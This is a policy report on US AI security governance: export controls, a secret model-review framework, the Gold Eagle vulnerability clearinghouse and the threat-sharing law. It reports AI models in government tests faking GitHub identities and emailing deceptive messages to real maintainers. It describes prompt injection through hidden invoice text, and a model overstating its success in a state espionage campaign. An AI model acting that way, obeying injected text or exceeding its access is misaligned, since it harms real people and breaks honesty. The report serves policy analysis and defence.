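Government testers can have the same trouble. In July the British AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the incidents are little evidence of how they behave for ordinary customers. But the incidents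 show that testing programmes need strong containment, or they can cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent.

### The export controls of June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took a much harder line with Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for everyone, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The company had released Fable widely only that week and said it disagreed with the government, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026).

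This is consistent with the order, because the ban on compulsory licences limits only what officials may do under section 3, and export control law is a separate power. But it changes how a developer will understand the word "voluntary". According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, participation may become close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

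The controls also cut off Anthropic's customers. Few banks probably depended on the model, which was only a few days old. An 18-day interruption would have been more disruptive if the department had taken the same step against a model that had run fraud filters for a year. European supervisors had worried about this kind of dependence on US suppliers, but in this case US customers lost access too.

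### The unpublished framework

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It then decided not to publish the framework. On 4 August it showed the document to staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but didn't let them photograph it. Outsiders know about the contents from people who were briefed.

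The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. It apparently defines neither criterion. One source told Axios (*Scoop*, September 2026) that the definition amounts to telling companies "you know what I mean". Axios also reported that it is unclear who the trusted partners are and whether any foreign government could be one (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

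The framework excludes models that anyone can download, which include the strongest Chinese ones. Officials said they might extend it to these models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. An extension seems unlikely to achieve much with Chinese developers. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the scheme relies on companies that want to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

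Critics with different politics disliked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, feared a "de facto licensing regime". McGuire wants firmer rules and Thierer wants fewer, but neither can check what the companies have agreed to.

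There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since attackers would learn from a published test which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to score well or badly on it. These reasons don't apply to the review procedure, so banks could safely know how long a review lasts, who takes part and what happens if a company refuses.

Axios found in September that the framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their unreleased models cause. An official replied that the White House was still working with industry on how to implement the framework. At that point, a US developer whose agent broke into an outside system during training had no more duty to disclose it under the framework than OpenAI had in Australia.

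### One vulnerability's way through Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of the order deals with flaws in ordinary software, which AI models now find much faster than people can repair them. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July.

Suppose two volunteers maintain a free software library that reads PDF files. The library has a flaw that lets a specially made file take over any computer that opens it. Vendor C uses the library so that a bank's assistant can read invoices. A hospital and a water company also have the library without knowing it, inside products they bought from others.

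A bank's security team runs a frontier model over the library's code and finds the flaw. Gold Eagle is supposed to coordinate such scans so that several companies don't pay to search the same code while other libraries go unchecked. The bank then reports the flaw through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone can submit a report, according to Cybersecurity Dive's account of the launch.

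That week, a cloud company and an independent researcher report the same flaw in different words. Gold Eagle's software should recognise that all three reports describe the same flaw. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA described this part of Gold Eagle in August as an addition to VINCE that takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Validating a report means establishing that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it. AI models produce many reports that look convincing but fail this test.

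Next, somebody has to decide how urgent the flaw is. A flaw in a library used by hospital systems should come before one in a library used by a photo app. VINCE passes the prioritised reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon that has handled such reports for decades. CERT/CC can then tell the volunteers privately and keep the details quiet until a patch exists, which is called coordinated disclosure. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes a senior official as saying that a team of industry and government engineers would also work on the fixes. For a commercial product, the vendor would normally write the fix.

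The patch then has to reach C, the hospital and the water company, which is difficult. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free logging tool. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, CISA and others needed months to find and fix the affected products because few vendors document which free components they use. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to locate the flaw. With AI, they can sometimes turn a new flaw into a working attack within minutes.

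The Record reported that in July the administrators were still building a way to send out vulnerability details without leaks. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A hospital that puts off an update because it can't switch off its machines that week remains exposed.

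The clearinghouse can help C only with flaws of this kind. Prompt injection probably falls largely outside the order, which refers only to "software vulnerabilities". When a hidden instruction in an invoice tricks A's model, there may be no faulty code to repair.

### Who runs it, and what it has achieved

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. The order also requires the Treasury to consult the NSA and the National Cyber Director. The Treasury leads partly because large banks were early users of Mythos. The White House mentioned open-source developers and critical infrastructure companies as partners but named none, and didn't say which AI companies had joined. Anthropic has said it would take part, and an official said Mythos would be among the models that search for flaws.

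There is very little evidence of results. At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had "already begun" to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. The government doesn't seem to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many flaws have been fixed, or how long the fixes took.

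Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, wanted the government to measure how many flaws get fixed, how fast, and how often they return, both before and after the launch. It's a good suggestion, since the programme gets harder to judge with each month that passes without a baseline.

### Whether finding flaws was ever the problem

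In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris makes the fullest case for doubt. She argues that finding bugs was never the bottleneck, and that organisations lack the staff and procedures to fix the ones they know about. Anthropic's public dashboard showed that only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid reports, about 6%, had led to a patch. She adds that Anthropic had stopped updating the dashboard in May, so the true share may have been higher. Her company sells help with such procedures, but the figures come from Anthropic, which would have little reason to understate the share patched.

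The usual reply is that the clearinghouse will save maintainers time by filtering the reports they receive. Moussouris accepts this, and a simple calculation shows how much filtering would help. Suppose the library's two volunteers receive 100 reports in a month, of which only 20 describe real, previously unreported flaws. They have 40 hours between them. Reading a report takes one hour, and repairing a flaw takes four.

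- Without a filter, and with good and bad reports evenly mixed, each report costs them 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 hours on average. They get through about 22 and repair four or five flaws.
- If Gold Eagle passes on only the 20 good reports, each one costs 1 + 4 = 5 hours, and they repair eight.

So a perfect filter would nearly double the repairs, a worthwhile gain. But 12 of the 20 real flaws would still be open at the end of the month, and the volunteers would need 100 hours to fix all 20. Money or engineers for the volunteers would help more than a better filter, so the official's promise of engineers would matter a great deal if it meant more than a handful of people.

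The filter may also be less useful than it was. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that organisations using Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones, and that the worry about validation is "probably a bit outdated". Lorenc isn't neutral, because Chainguard runs Athena, one of several private schemes that overlap with Gold Eagle. He still thought the government had a very important role in telling people about vulnerabilities and how to respond.

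CERT/CC might itself become a bottleneck. Moussouris says it doesn't have the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. In March the security firm Mandiant said patches were already arriving an average of seven days after working attacks. A month's wait in VINCE would lengthen that delay, unless the bank had also told the maintainers directly, as most people who find flaws will probably keep doing.

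### A target, and a question of trust

The 12 unrepaired flaws in the example would sit in a central store, along with those from every other library. A spy agency or criminal gang that got into the store would have a list of confirmed ways to break into hospitals, banks and power companies. Moussouris calls this a "bug jackpot". She also points out that CISA access keys sat in a public code repository for six months, which casts doubt on the government's ability to guard such a list.

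Encryption, tight limits on access and quick deletion would reduce the danger of keeping vulnerability reports in one store. The danger grows with the number of unpatched flaws, so faster patching would also make the store a less attractive target. Spreading the reports among many vendors would avoid a single target, but then nobody would see when several industries use the same vulnerable library. Central storage is reasonable if the store is very well protected, but the government has said little about how it protects it.

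Suppliers have other reasons to hesitate. Moussouris says researchers and vendors have trusted relationships with CERT/CC and CISA, but not with the Treasury. A supplier may also wonder who else will see an unpatched flaw, because the NSA both defends government systems and spies on foreign ones, and such a flaw is useful for both. Banks have a further worry. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), regulators may eventually refer to the clearinghouse in what they expect of banks. The clearinghouse could then come up in a bank's examination, even though the bank joined voluntarily.

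Sending reports to CERT/CC partly addresses the complaint about the Treasury, since suppliers would often deal with people they already know. The legal protection is less certain because Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 Sharing Act, which shields companies that share threat information and was due to expire at the end of September. A senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act.

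Some critics would rather the government hadn't built anything new. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, which sells security for AI-written code, says the private sector is already doing this well. Private efforts besides Athena include Akrites, which the Linux Foundation runs with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat. Stamos would spend the money on restoring CISA, the agency Congress gave this job, which has lost staff and partnerships under Trump.

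One of the clearinghouse's supporters, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, described it as a way to "level the playing field" by sharing what AI finds with the wider security community. This is the best argument for a public scheme, because a rural water company probably doesn't belong to any private scheme like Athena, which counts JPMorgan Chase as a member. The government also has information that private schemes lack, such as which industries a foreign state is currently trying to break into, and can use it to decide which flaws to prioritize.

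Even then, one ranking can't suit everyone. Moussouris notes that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency would often be right to install the same patches in different orders. Gold Eagle can tell the water company that a flaw is dangerous and that attackers are using it, but only the company knows whether the affected computer runs a pump or an office printer. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

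### The September accord and the October task force

On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The same day, six AI companies signed an accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

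Internal controls and audits bear more directly on an AI supplier's security than anything in section 3 of the June order. A serious audit could show whether A's model is easy to steal or its agents can escape. But the accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. A bank would want to know who chooses the auditor and who reads the report. From 2028, Illinois law will require large developers to have an independent audit, whether or not they have signed the accord.

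On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was absent from the project. That is odd, because CISA is the federal agency whose main work is helping critical infrastructure defend itself, and the June order gave it a role in both the testing and the clearinghouse. A water company with a question about an AI supplier might now reasonably call CISA, the Treasury or the task force.

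### Working with companies instead of regulating them

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the September event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. This approach has considerable advantages, most obviously speed. The agencies had a framework within 60 days, while the federal rule on reporting cyber incidents was still unfinished four years after Congress asked for it. Models also change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and its successor, Astra, by 9 September, so the 90-day review in the earlier draft would have lasted longer than the gap between two flagship models.

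Cooperation can also give officials access and explanations that a regulator would struggle to get. Developers have given government testers models with reduced safeguards, which they would be more reluctant to do for an agency that could fine them over the results. They also know their models best, and can explain a strange result quickly if they don't have to involve lawyers. The White House would add that strict US regulation wouldn't slow Chinese developers. If regulation delayed US models that help defenders, hospitals and banks could be left without the tools to counter new attacks.

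There is some evidence for this view. Every major US developer had agreed to testing before the June order. OpenAI worked with the government ahead of GPT-5.6, and Google gave it early access to a security model in July. The export controls also suggest that the government can still act when cooperation breaks down.

These arguments are strongest for Gold Eagle. A bank that reports a flaw gets help fixing it, so reporting mostly serves both the bank's interest and the public's. Requiring people to hand over vulnerabilities might only make them search less. Where Gold Eagle falls short, the main reason is a lack of money, staff and trust, which mandatory reporting wouldn't provide.

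Testing models is different because the companies' interests and the public's can conflict when testing matters most. A company has little to lose by agreeing to a review when it expects a good result and has time to spare, but much more if it has found something alarming or a rival is about to release a better model. The company that most needs checking therefore has the strongest reason to submit its model late, submit a less risky version or not take part. Because the framework is secret, customers and Congress couldn't tell if it did any of these.

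Export controls are a poor substitute for ordinary oversight. In June they removed two models from the market altogether, after one had already gone on general sale. The government lacks an intermediate power, such as one to inspect A's test environment and order A to repair a particular weakness. Congress would have to create that power, and members at the House hearing on 2 December still leaned towards thinking that existing law might be enough. Until Congress acts, if A skips the review and uses the model internally, the government can step in only if it finds out in time.

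## The US law that protects companies sharing threat information

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act). The law protects companies from lawsuits and some other legal trouble when they voluntarily share threat information with each other or with the government. Many people call it CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA, which dates from 2018. The protections have lapsed twice since September 2025, and the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026.

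*America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an early example of the problem Congress wanted to solve. In May 2000, a financial industry group learned of the ILOVEYOU computer worm hours before the government did, but didn't directly alert the relevant agencies. The worm eventually reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices. At the time, a company that reported a weakness in its systems risked shareholder lawsuits, antitrust scrutiny and the exposure of its secrets to competitors.

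### What companies can share, and what protects them

The protections apply to two kinds of information. The first is a "cyber threat indicator", which means information needed to describe or identify any of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as odd traffic that seems meant to gather technical details
- a way to defeat a security control or exploit a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself
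- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- the channels through which attackers control computers they have taken over
- the harm from an incident, including a description of the stolen data
- any other attribute of a threat, if no other law forbids disclosing it

The second is a "defensive measure", which is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat when applied to a computer system. This includes a rule that blocks a malicious file, but not a program that damages the attacker's computers.

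Both definitions depend on the term "cybersecurity threat", which the Act defines as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The term excludes actions protected by the First Amendment and actions that only violate a consumer terms-of-service agreement.

If a company shares such information in the way the Act requires, nobody can successfully sue it for sharing. When it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to get this immunity. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, though they still can't fix prices. The information is exempt from federal and state public-records requests, and regulators can't use it to punish the company's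 lawful activities. The Act doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over the breach itself, so a bank's customers can still sue if their data leaked and the bank's security was poor.

In return, the company must remove any personal information that it knows at the time of sharing isn't directly related to the threat. For example, a company warning others about a fraudulent email would normally keep the sender's address and delete the recipients' names.

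### Which AI threats fit the definitions

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, so companies must fit AI threats into these older categories. Sometimes that is easy. Suppose vendor C finds a program on its servers sending data to an unfamiliar internet address. The attackers are using the address to control the program, so C can share both, just as a company that doesn't sell AI could.

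The law applies less clearly to prompt injection. If a hidden line in an invoice instructs the bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance, the text is a way to defeat a security control, and C can probably share it. A filter that catches the text would be a defensive measure. But if the text instead gets the model to ignore its safety rules and explain how to make a poison, somebody could get hurt, yet the attack hasn't harmed a computer system or its data, and a model's trained refusals may not count as a security control. The category for tricking legitimate users might not cover the attack either, because it's doubtful that a model is a "user".

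The hardest case is an account that someone is using to plan an attack. Developer A notices a customer asking its model for a list of a hospital's servers and then for code to break into one of them. The Act counts an action as a threat if it "may result" in an unauthorised effort, so A can probably share the code and the list of servers even though nobody has attacked the hospital yet. It is less clear whether A can share the customer's name, email address and payment details. These could help others recognise an attacker, but the customer might be a security tester whom the hospital hired. The full conversation may contain a lot of personal material unrelated to the attack, which A would have to remove. If the customer has only broken A's consumer terms of service, there is no "threat" and the Act does not protect A.

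Other laws restrict what A may tell the government about its customers' communications, and the Act overrides those laws only for information that fits its definitions. Guessing wrong about whether information fits could therefore be expensive for A.

Developers also have the most information to contribute about these accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign, CNAS reports. Anthropic found the campaign through its own monitoring and could see the group's instructions to the model, whereas a victim might have seen only some suspicious traffic.

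CNAS also wants Congress to cover distillation explicitly. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a competing model on the answers. Knowing the pattern of questions and the accounts involved would help other developers. But the rival may use ordinary paid accounts without breaking into anything, so this could be a breach of contract rather than a cybersecurity threat.

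Michael Daniel, a co-author of the CNAS article, leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which member companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should still update them. The Department of Homeland Security could have reduced the doubt without waiting for Congress, but according to CNAS, the November 2025 update to its guidance on the Act doesn't mention AI.

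### Why useful sharing may not happen

Suppose a bank discovers a new kind of attack and could save 20 other banks $200,000 each by warning them. Its lawyers see a 5% chance that sharing will lead to a $20 million lawsuit, so the expected legal cost is $1 million.

- Benefit to the other banks: 20 × $200,000 = $4 million
- Cost to the bank that shares: 5% × $20 million = $1 million
- Net gain for the whole group: $3 million

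The bank that shares gets none of the $4 million. It would lose $1 million by sending the warning, so it keeps quiet.

Immunity might reduce the bank's cost to $50,000, for the staff who check the warning and remove personal data. The group would then gain $3.95 million, but the bank would still lose $50,000. It might share anyway, out of goodwill or because it expects the others to share in return. The Act doesn't reward or require sharing.

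Legal doubt brings back much of the original cost. If developer A faced the same costs but saw only an even chance that the Act covered a customer's conversation, it would expect to pay $50,000 + 0.5 × $1 million = $550,000. A company that fears the Act might lapse has a similar problem.

Groups can do better if they require members to contribute. If all 21 banks send one such warning a year, each receives 20 warnings worth $4 million in total. A bank that sent none would save $50,000 and still receive the others' warnings, unless the other banks excluded it. If they would, contributing is worth $3.95 million a year to each bank with immunity, and $3 million without it. A group that enforces contributions could therefore survive the loss of the Act, though its members would be worse off. An open exchange that lets members receive warnings without sending any is likely to depend on a few generous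 contributors, whatever the law is.

### The automated exchange and its audits

The government's main exchange under the Act, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), is of this open kind. The Department of Homeland Security started it in 2016, and CISA runs it. A company or agency signs an agreement and connects a server to its security equipment. CISA's system then sends it indicators in a machine-readable format, so a firewall can block a malicious address before anyone has read about it. Membership is free, and members can choose whether to contribute their own indicators.

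In September 2024 the department's inspector general published an audit of the exchange's performance in 2021 and 2022. The number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. This was mainly because one federal agency, which had been sharing about 9 million indicators, stopped in 2022 over security concerns. CISA had also paused recruiting members that May. The auditors also criticised missing information on the programme's funding, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

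A follow-up audit a year later, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), has figures up to 2024:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal participants | 52 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Other participants | 252 | 117 | 71 | 87 |
| Indicators and defensive measures shared | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

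Most of the recovery in 2024 came from a single cybersecurity platform. It joined that March and supplied more than 4 million items to each of two collections, one for federal agencies and one for all members. These made up 83% of the first collection and 89% of the second. Without the platform, the total would have been below 2.3 million. The total may also count some items twice if the platform sent the same ones to both collections.

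CISA told the auditors that the exchange cost an average of $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants. It said that it had no near-term plans to close the exchange even if the Act expired, and that it was working on a new strategy for recruiting participants.

The number of indicators is a poor measure of value. In the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the inspectors general of seven federal bodies reviewed the same two years. While the exchange's total grew almost tenfold from 2023 to 2024, the number of indicators the Justice Department received from it fell by a third. The Commerce Department complained that many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. A security team at the Treasury said information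 from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. That is often too late for a malicious address, because attackers can abandon it within days.

Some members find the exchange useful. The Homeland Security auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and the private ones who replied called it an effective tool. But only ten replied, and satisfied members may have been more likely to reply.

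The exchange's problems also don't prove that the Act has failed, because companies are still protected when they share by email, by phone or through an ISAC (an information sharing and analysis centre for one industry), and nobody counts most of that sharing. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing, and that outside organisations had no readily available way to share before it. The joint report also found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. Yet the Justice Department told its inspector general that some companies still feared antitrust trouble, almost ten years after Congress exempted this kind of sharing. The Act has probably made companies more willing to share, but none of these reviews measured how many attacks it prevented.

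### Two lapses and three short extensions

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and then failed to renew it on time.

| Dates | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force under the original law |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed, during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the law that ended the shutdown |
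| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another temporary spending law |

*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) cites CISA's guidance for the dates of the two lapses. On 8 December the House introduced a bill to extend the Act again, through 19 March 2027, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

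Expiry doesn't make sharing illegal, and information that companies shared before it remains protected. The February renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to the legal analysis *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. So companies that kept sharing during the lapses seem to have been protected, but they couldn't have known in October 2025 that they would be. In *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine welcomed the renewal but said that repeated lapses and short extensions made it hard for companies to plan.

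### Whether sharing fell

No one seems to have published counts of how much companies shared during the lapses, so the evidence consists of forecasts and impressions. CNAS quotes the most alarming forecast, from a congressional staff member who expected "maybe an 80 to 90 percent reduction" if the Act expired. During the first lapse, some companies said they would continue sharing and others declined to say, according to *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), an article from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank.

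In October 2026 Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing while the Act lacked a long-term extension. His statement is somewhat more credible because he wants the Act renewed, which gave him a reason to report a collapse. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

If Daniel is right, the forecast was wrong about short lapses, but it could still be right about a permanent one. Companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the Act within weeks, and many probably had contracts and habits that kept them sharing information, like the banks' group with its strict rules. AI developers are newer to this and may be among the organisations that put off joining.

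The effect of the lapses is even harder to isolate because other changes may also have reduced sharing. Daniel said that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts because it had fewer staff and less funding. The Department of Homeland Security had also closed a council where companies and officials met confidentially, and FDD reports that oil and gas leaders then refused to share a working group's findings with the government.

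### The fight over renewal

Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November 2026 to extend the Act for ten years through the annual defence bill. They included the US Chamber of Commerce and groups for aviation, telecommunications and technology companies. According to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026), they argued that AI can now find and exploit vulnerabilities so quickly that defenders have to share threat information faster, and that defenders need legal certainty to do so. The House's version of the bill includes such an extension, but the Senate's doesn't.

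These groups represent the companies that get the immunity, so their support is no surprise, but their point about uncertainty has independent backing. Experts consulted for GAO's November assessment of AI and cybersecurity said doubts about liability were a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, Bureaucracy Times reports. The experts also thought AI-specific threats were hard to report because the Act is old.

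The White House has wanted a ten-year renewal of the law since at least 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and its cyber officials have pressed Congress for a simple extension.

The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He says he will support a long renewal if Congress adds a provision to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to efforts by the agency CISA under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work limited free speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, blames Paul for the impasse and accuses him of confusing the law with the agency.

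Paul's concern about officials pressuring private companies is reasonable, and it makes sense to raise it over a law that relies on companies trusting CISA with their information. But the Act gives CISA no power over what people post, and its definition of a threat excludes speech that the First Amendment protects. Congress could pass his provision separately, though he has a practical reason to refuse, since a popular bill with a deadline gives him far more influence than his own bill would.

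CNAS says Paul has also sought to remove the protection from lawsuits. In the example of the 20 banks, that would return the sharer's expected cost to about $1 million, and the Act would have little effect on its decision whether to share.

Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed the original bill in 2015 because they feared that companies would hand over customers' personal information and that the government would use it for purposes other than computer security. The law requires companies to remove unrelated personal details only if they know the details are there, and it allows the government to use what it receives to investigate some other crimes, such as identity theft and espionage.

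The record since then is reassuring but limited. In the joint report, all seven federal bodies said they knew of no harm to privacy and had received no notices about a failure to remove personal data. Senior prosecutors couldn't recall using information shared under the Act as evidence. But these are mostly the agencies' own statements, and the Justice Department doesn't count how often shared information is used as evidence. Shared information could also have started an investigation without appearing in court.

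CNAS thinks ten years of practice have largely settled the privacy question. That is fairly convincing for malicious addresses and files, which contain little private information, but much less so for conversations with an AI model, in which people discuss their health, work and families. If Congress extends the definitions to cover suspicious accounts, it would be sensible to tighten the rule on personal data too, for instance by requiring developers to share the attack code and account identifiers before any conversation text.

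Daniel suggests extending the current text for the medium term to give Congress time to make such changes. A House committee unanimously approved a version with selected changes in 2025, but the full House hasn't voted on it. The Congressional Research Service also raises the possibility of requiring some companies to share, such as cloud providers and security firms that collect threat information from many customers. That would address the missing incentive directly, but it could also flood the exchange with poor indicators from companies that share only to comply.

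Paul will lose his chairmanship in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak reports that Senator Maggie Hassan is likely to succeed him, and she has co-sponsored Peters's bill to extend the Act for ten years without changes. That bill would end the repeated lapses, but developer A would still have the same doubts about what it can share.

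## The planned AI information-sharing centre and the existing ones

The 2015 Sharing Act protects companies that share threat information, but it doesn't give them anyone to share it with. In most US industries, companies share it through an ISAC (information sharing and analysis centre). In July 2025 the Trump administration announced plans for an AI-ISAC, but the centre doesn't seem to have launched by early December 2026. AI companies and their customers still rely on the older ISACs, on a group the developers run themselves, and on CISA, which has far fewer staff than two years ago.

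### How an ISAC works

ISACs go back to 1998, when President Clinton encouraged each critical industry to set one up. Members pay a yearly fee, usually based on their size or the level of service they want. The fees fund analysts who collect, check and distribute reports. The government neither runs nor licenses these centres.

The Space ISAC, for example, serves companies that build and operate satellites. Visner (2026), who testified for the centre before a House subcommittee in April, says its industry and academic members lead it and provide most of its money. Its watch centre in Colorado Springs looks for threats in data from members, partners and public sources. The Space ISAC has written agreements with several US agencies, with NATO, and with authorities in eight other places, including Australia and the United Kingdom.

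Suppose a satellite operator uses an AI assistant from vendor C, and a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the assistant email confidential files to a stranger. In a typical ISAC, the operator sends the analysts the hidden text and the stranger's address. The analysts ask whether other members have seen the same thing, then write a report with advice on how to block it. They leave out the operator's name if it prefers, since the readers include its competitors. Omitting the name offers less protection in a small industry, because if only three members use C's assistant, the others can guess which one reported the attack.

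The Space ISAC uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used set of labels, to control who may pass a report on.

| Label | Who may see the report |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber, strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need it |
| Green | The wider community, but not the public |
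| Clear | Anyone |

These labels have no legal force of their own, so an ISAC relies on its membership rules and on members' fear of losing access to enforce them. The labels also fit AI supply chains rather badly. If another member receives an amber report about C's assistant, it may warn its own clients, but it needs the source's permission to warn C, because C is its supplier, even though C is the company that can fix the problem.

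### What Anthropic saw in September 2025

The Chinese espionage campaign that relied on Anthropic's model is the best example of what a model developer can contribute. The group behind it attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It published a report on 13 November, about two months after the first signs.

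| | What it could see | What it probably couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The accounts, the instructions and the list of targets | Whether the group also used other developers' models |
| A targeted company | Strange activity on its own systems | That a model was doing the work, or who the other targets were |
| Another developer | Its own customers' behaviour | Which accounts Anthropic had banned, and why |

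Even for activity on its own service, Anthropic needed the targets' help to establish what the group had taken, because the model's reports sometimes overstated its success, for instance by including login details that didn't work. The targets needed Anthropic even more, because the attackers had posed as security testers and split the job into small tasks, and only someone who could see many of those tasks together would have recognised a campaign.

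Information sharing seems to have served direct victims fairly well, since they could hear from Anthropic within days. Everyone else had to wait for the public report, and several security researchers complained that it contained almost none of the technical details, such as addresses and files, that defenders could add to their filters. Anthropic may have given the authorities more detail in private.

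Companies often delay publication to avoid alerting the attackers, but here the bans had already alerted them. An amber report through an ISAC could have reached hundreds of security teams in September without naming any victim. It is hard to say whether the report would have stopped anything, because a capable group can change its addresses quickly. The other developers would probably have gained most, because they could have searched for the same pattern of requests on their own services.

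### From the Action Plan to December 2026

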